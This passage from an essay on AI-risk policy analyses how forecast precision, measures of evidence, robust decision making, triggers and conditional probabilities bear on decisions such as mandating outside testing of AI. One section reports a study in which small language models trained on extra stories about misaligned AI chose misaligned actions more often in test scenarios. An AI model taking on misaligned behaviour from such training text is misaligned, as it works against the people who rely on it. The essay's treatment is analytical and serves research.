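Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "experts say 1%" does not justify a burdensome restriction. But a government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to act, and either way it makes an assumption about the risk. It can at least publish the break-even probability, above which the restriction would be worthwhile, and explain why it believes the risk is higher or lower.

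### What a vague word costs

In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much accuracy is lost through such wording.

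Researchers took 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. American intelligence analysts often write "we judge" before a conclusion, which means only that the conclusion is more likely than not. To imitate this, the researchers replaced every forecast above 50% with 75% and every forecast below 50% with 25%. They also rounded the forecasts to finer scales and recalculated the Brier scores.

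| Scale | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels ("we judge") | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three levels (low, moderate or high confidence) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels (from "remote" to "almost certain") | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven levels as officially defined in 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are so large partly because their original errors were very small. Their median increases were lower, ranging from 142% with two levels to 1.7% with the official seven. For most people, seven well-defined words preserve nearly all the information in a number, while two or three lose much of it.

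The results for small probabilities matter most for AI risk, and they are mixed. Rounding to the scale with seven equal levels changes every forecast below about 14% to 7%. This made superforecasters' forecasts in that range 86% worse on average. For all forecasters together, the mean score in that range got 3.4% worse but the median improved slightly, and under a logarithmic score both the mean and the median improved. Ordinary forecasters' very low probabilities were evidently often too low.

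Rounding can badly distort a cost-benefit calculation even if it barely changes a Brier score. LEAP's 0.08% and 1% would both be rounded to 7%, and outside testing would then appear to prevent an expected loss of 14 instead of 0.16 or 2. A policymaker who hears only that the risk is "remote" therefore cannot make the calculation.

Friedman and colleagues make a good case for stating AI risks as numbers, but these results don't show that anyone can tell 0.08% from 1%. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide if they were equal. The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average.

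### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends reporting other measures alongside a probability to show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn gives an example in which you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is then 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance.

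Lohn calls the share of evidence in favour "Belief", which here is 1/6, or 17%. "Plausibility" is the share that the evidence has not ruled out, which is 4/6, or 67%. If you judge only from the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is the evidence for it divided by all the evidence, or 1/3. These numbers measure different things, and people who argue about "the chance" of an AI catastrophe may each mean a different one.

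Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. One might assign a weight of 0.25 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.75 to evidence against it and 0 to ignorance. Another might assign 0.001 to evidence for, 0.003 to evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance. Both imply a probability of 25%, but the first expert claims to know everything relevant, while the second says that hardly anything is known and would presumably value more research highly.

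The method could also show where two camps disagree. Lohn notes that a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could have the same Belief in it, 0.05%. The sceptic would claim far more evidence against catastrophe, 49.95% compared with the expert's 0.15%. Nobody has put these questions to the two camps, so this is only a possibility.

Combining several experts' answers is more troublesome. Suppose one expert has a Belief of 15% and another 20%. If both are ignorant about the rest, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both instead treat the rest as evidence against, the calculation has three parts:

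- they agree on a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- they agree on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce values of 3%, 4.2% or 32%.

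Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Ten experts who each had a Belief of 15% and no evidence against would have a combined Belief of 80%. If they had all read the same papers, that figure would be far too high. For such cases, Lohn suggests a different rule, logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that experts may find these numbers no easier to estimate than probabilities. A policymaker also still has to decide how much weight to give ignorance, which is close to choosing a probability. For the expert with 0.996 ignorance, Belief is 0.1%, below the 0.5% break-even point for outside testing, while Plausibility is 99.7%, far above it. The most useful part of the proposal is its simplest, that policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it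 is against one.

### Looking for a plan's weak points

Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Participants first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and search the results for the conditions under which each plan succeeds or fails. The group uses these findings to improve the plan, and the analysts test it again.

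*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used the method. The agency's 25-year plan, written in 2005, ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and it failed in about 120, meaning that costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. Failure required three things to happen together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

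The agency then considered checking every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand, and taking further action if the gap passed a set limit. This change alone cut failures from 120 to about 30. The final version, which also expanded water recycling and storage early, had 25 failures. People who doubted climate change could support it too, because the extra steps would depend on what the agency observed.

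In another case, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If that share was almost anything above zero, renewal would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee.

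Both accounts come from the people who developed the method, so they are not neutral evidence of its success, but they show how it can change a debate. Members of Congress now had to agree only on whether the true figure was likely to lie within a wide range, rather than on a forecast of terrorism.

A simplified version of the calculation for outside testing can be done by hand. The table shows the expected loss that testing prevents, minus the cost of testing. The 0.3% risk is the LEAP experts' overall estimate for 2030.

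| Risk of catastrophe | Testing removes 5% of the risk | Testing removes 20% | Testing removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | −0.96 | −0.84 | −0.60 |
| 0.3% | −0.85 | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| 1% | −0.50 | +1.00 | +4.00 |

Testing is worthwhile in three of the nine cases. The table is useful because it shows that to support testing, someone must believe the risk multiplied by the share of it that testing removes exceeds 0.1%. The three-in-nine count is not a probability, just as the water plan's 120 failures in 200 futures do not by themselves mean it has a 60% chance of failing.

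Robust decision making therefore postpones probability judgements instead of eliminating them. Participants must decide which futures to include, and later whether the conditions that would make a plan fail are likely enough to justify a more expensive one. The method also requires a model that connects the plan to its results. Water agencies have one because hydrologists understand how rain reaches a reservoir. No comparable model can calculate how much a safety measure would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system.

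### Asking for surprises

Planners can test a plan only against futures that someone has thought of, and the wording they use to ask for those futures affects how broadly people think. Planners in Shell's tradition usually ask for "plausible" extremes rather than "probable" ones, hoping that people will think more broadly. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 264 people with university degrees. Participants studied diagrams of the causes of British house prices and of deaths from COVID-19, and learned the current figures. They then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Depending on their group, the instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

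The gap between the high and low house prices averaged about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising", when the current median price was £264,244. "Surprising" also produced wider ranges on average for COVID-19 deaths, but the effect was smaller and a few enormous answers influenced it heavily. "Plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly on deaths and differed only slightly on house prices.

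This is an easy way to improve a scenario workshop. An organiser could ask for a surprisingly good and a surprisingly bad state of AI control in 2030, and add the answers to the list of futures in which a plan has to work. But the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured the width of their ranges, not whether the ranges were more accurate. Nobody could afford to prepare for every surprise, so somebody still has to decide which ones are likely enough to spend money on.

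### Waiting for a trigger

The water agency's regular checks suggest another approach, which is to decide in advance how to respond to specific events. An AI company might promise to stop deploying a model if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, or a government might prepare emergency powers that take effect after a serious incident. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and respond as conditions change.

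A good trigger lets people act together even if their probabilities are far apart. Suppose two officials would both halt a model's deployment if they thought it had more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, but one currently gives it 5% and the other 0.5%. A test that raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would be too weak a trigger for them. An alarm should raise the first official's estimate to 30% but the second's to only 4%, so they would still disagree about whether to halt.

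With a better test that raises a false alarm for only 1% of safe models, an alarm would raise the two estimates to 81% and 29%. Both officials would then halt deployment, even though one's initial estimate was ten times the other's. They would still need to agree roughly on how reliable the test is. The test also misses one dangerous model in five, so the absence of an alarm should not reassure them completely.

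That agreement may be hard to reach for AI because, as METR notes, experts disagree widely about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. A company can commit to act when a model passes a certain score, but choosing the score requires judging how dangerous such a model would be.

Waiting can also make outside testing less effective. Suppose slow and rapid progress are equally likely, with LEAP's risks of 0.08% and 1%, and testing introduced now would remove 20% of the risk. It would prevent an expected loss of 1.08 at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.08. If a government could wait to see how fast AI progresses and introduce testing only in the rapid case, it would gain 1 in that case and nothing in the slow case. The average gain would be 0.5, so waiting would be much better. But if the delay means that testing removes only 10% of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of 1 at a cost of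 1, and waiting gains nothing.

Anyone relying on a trigger must estimate at least three probabilities: how often it will fail to warn, how often it will give false alarms, and how likely it is that enough time will remain to act. They must also judge whether the people who made the commitment will keep it. If the chance of that is only 50% and the measure costs the same either way, it removes half as much risk on average, so its break-even probability doubles.

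### When the forecast changes the outcome

Publishing a forecast of AI risk can change the risk, because governments and companies respond to forecasts. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20% if nobody gave a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 20% would then lower the risk to 10%, making the forecast wrong. The only forecast that would remain correct after publication is about 13.3%, because 20 − 0.5 × 13.3 ≈ 13.3.

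Sometimes no single published forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself affects the risk. If a government acts only on forecasts of at least 10%, and acting cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, every forecast will be wrong. A forecast of 10% or more leads to a risk of 5%, while a lower one leaves the risk at 20%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional figures, 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts.

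Forecasts might also influence AI systems directly, because developers train these systems on text from the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then described situations to the models, some from *AI 2027*, and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, while adding similar texts about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

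The results from Tice and colleagues are only weak evidence that pessimistic scenarios make AI more dangerous. The added texts made up about 1% of the training data and included thousands of documents for each situation, far more than any single forecast would contribute. The pessimistic texts made no difference on questions that the researchers hadn't written texts to match. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model given extra stories about misalignment chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, although other ways of adding such stories did have a lasting bad effect. The benefit of the positive texts was larger and lasted through that training. Based on these results, developers have more reason to add good examples than to worry about published forecasts.

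### The probability given the policy

A policymaker deciding whether to adopt a measure needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it. Most published forecasts give an overall probability, which already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to illustrate the problem. If people are sure to deflect any large asteroid, the overall chance that one will wipe us out is close to zero, but people still need to prepare to deflect asteroids.

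The same error is easy to make with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain safety law has an 80% chance of passing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% with the law and 4.2% without it. The law would lower the risk by four percentage points, so if a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the law would prevent an expected loss of 40. It would be worth passing at a cost of 15. But a legislator who sees only the overall risk, which is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 4.2%, or 1%, will think the law can prevent an expected loss of at most 10 and is a waste of money.

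The legislator should therefore adopt the law if

P(catastrophe without the law) − P(catastrophe with the law) > C ÷ L

This is the break-even rule in another form. In the earlier version, p must be the risk without the measure. Both probabilities must reflect what the law would cause, not what its passing would suggest about how great the danger is.

LEAP's figures depend on the pace of AI progress but not on any particular policy. Some forecasters who gave the Forecasting Research Institute low estimates assumed that governments would respond to early warnings. A government that cites the resulting 1% as a reason not to act would be relying on precautions it has not yet taken.

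The MIT study comes closer to what policymakers need, because its experts estimated each risk with and without further measures. But those measures were a general package, so policymakers can't tell from the difference between the two estimates what any one law would achieve.

Nobody can say what the risk of AI catastrophe would be without any safety work, because companies already work on keeping their systems under control to satisfy customers who want reliable products. The commenter thought this makes probabilities of catastrophe useless, but a legislator only needs to compare the risk under current rules with the risk under those rules plus one new law. That difference is still hard to estimate.

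### What a usable set of weights must state

A set of scenario weights is ready for use in a decision if it states:

- the outcome, the deadline and the rule for deciding whether it happened, such as "AI causes at least 50 deaths in one event by the end of 2030, as judged by a named panel"
- a weight for every possibility, including futures that fit none of the descriptions
- which policies the forecasters assumed, and how the weights would change under the specific measure being considered
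- who made the estimates, how widely they differed and how the organisers combined them
- which parts rest on measurements and which on judgement, with the main evidence for and against
- which observations before the deadline would change the weights, and by roughly how much
- the range of probabilities that the forecasters consider reasonable, so that a reader can see whether a measure's break-even point lies inside it.
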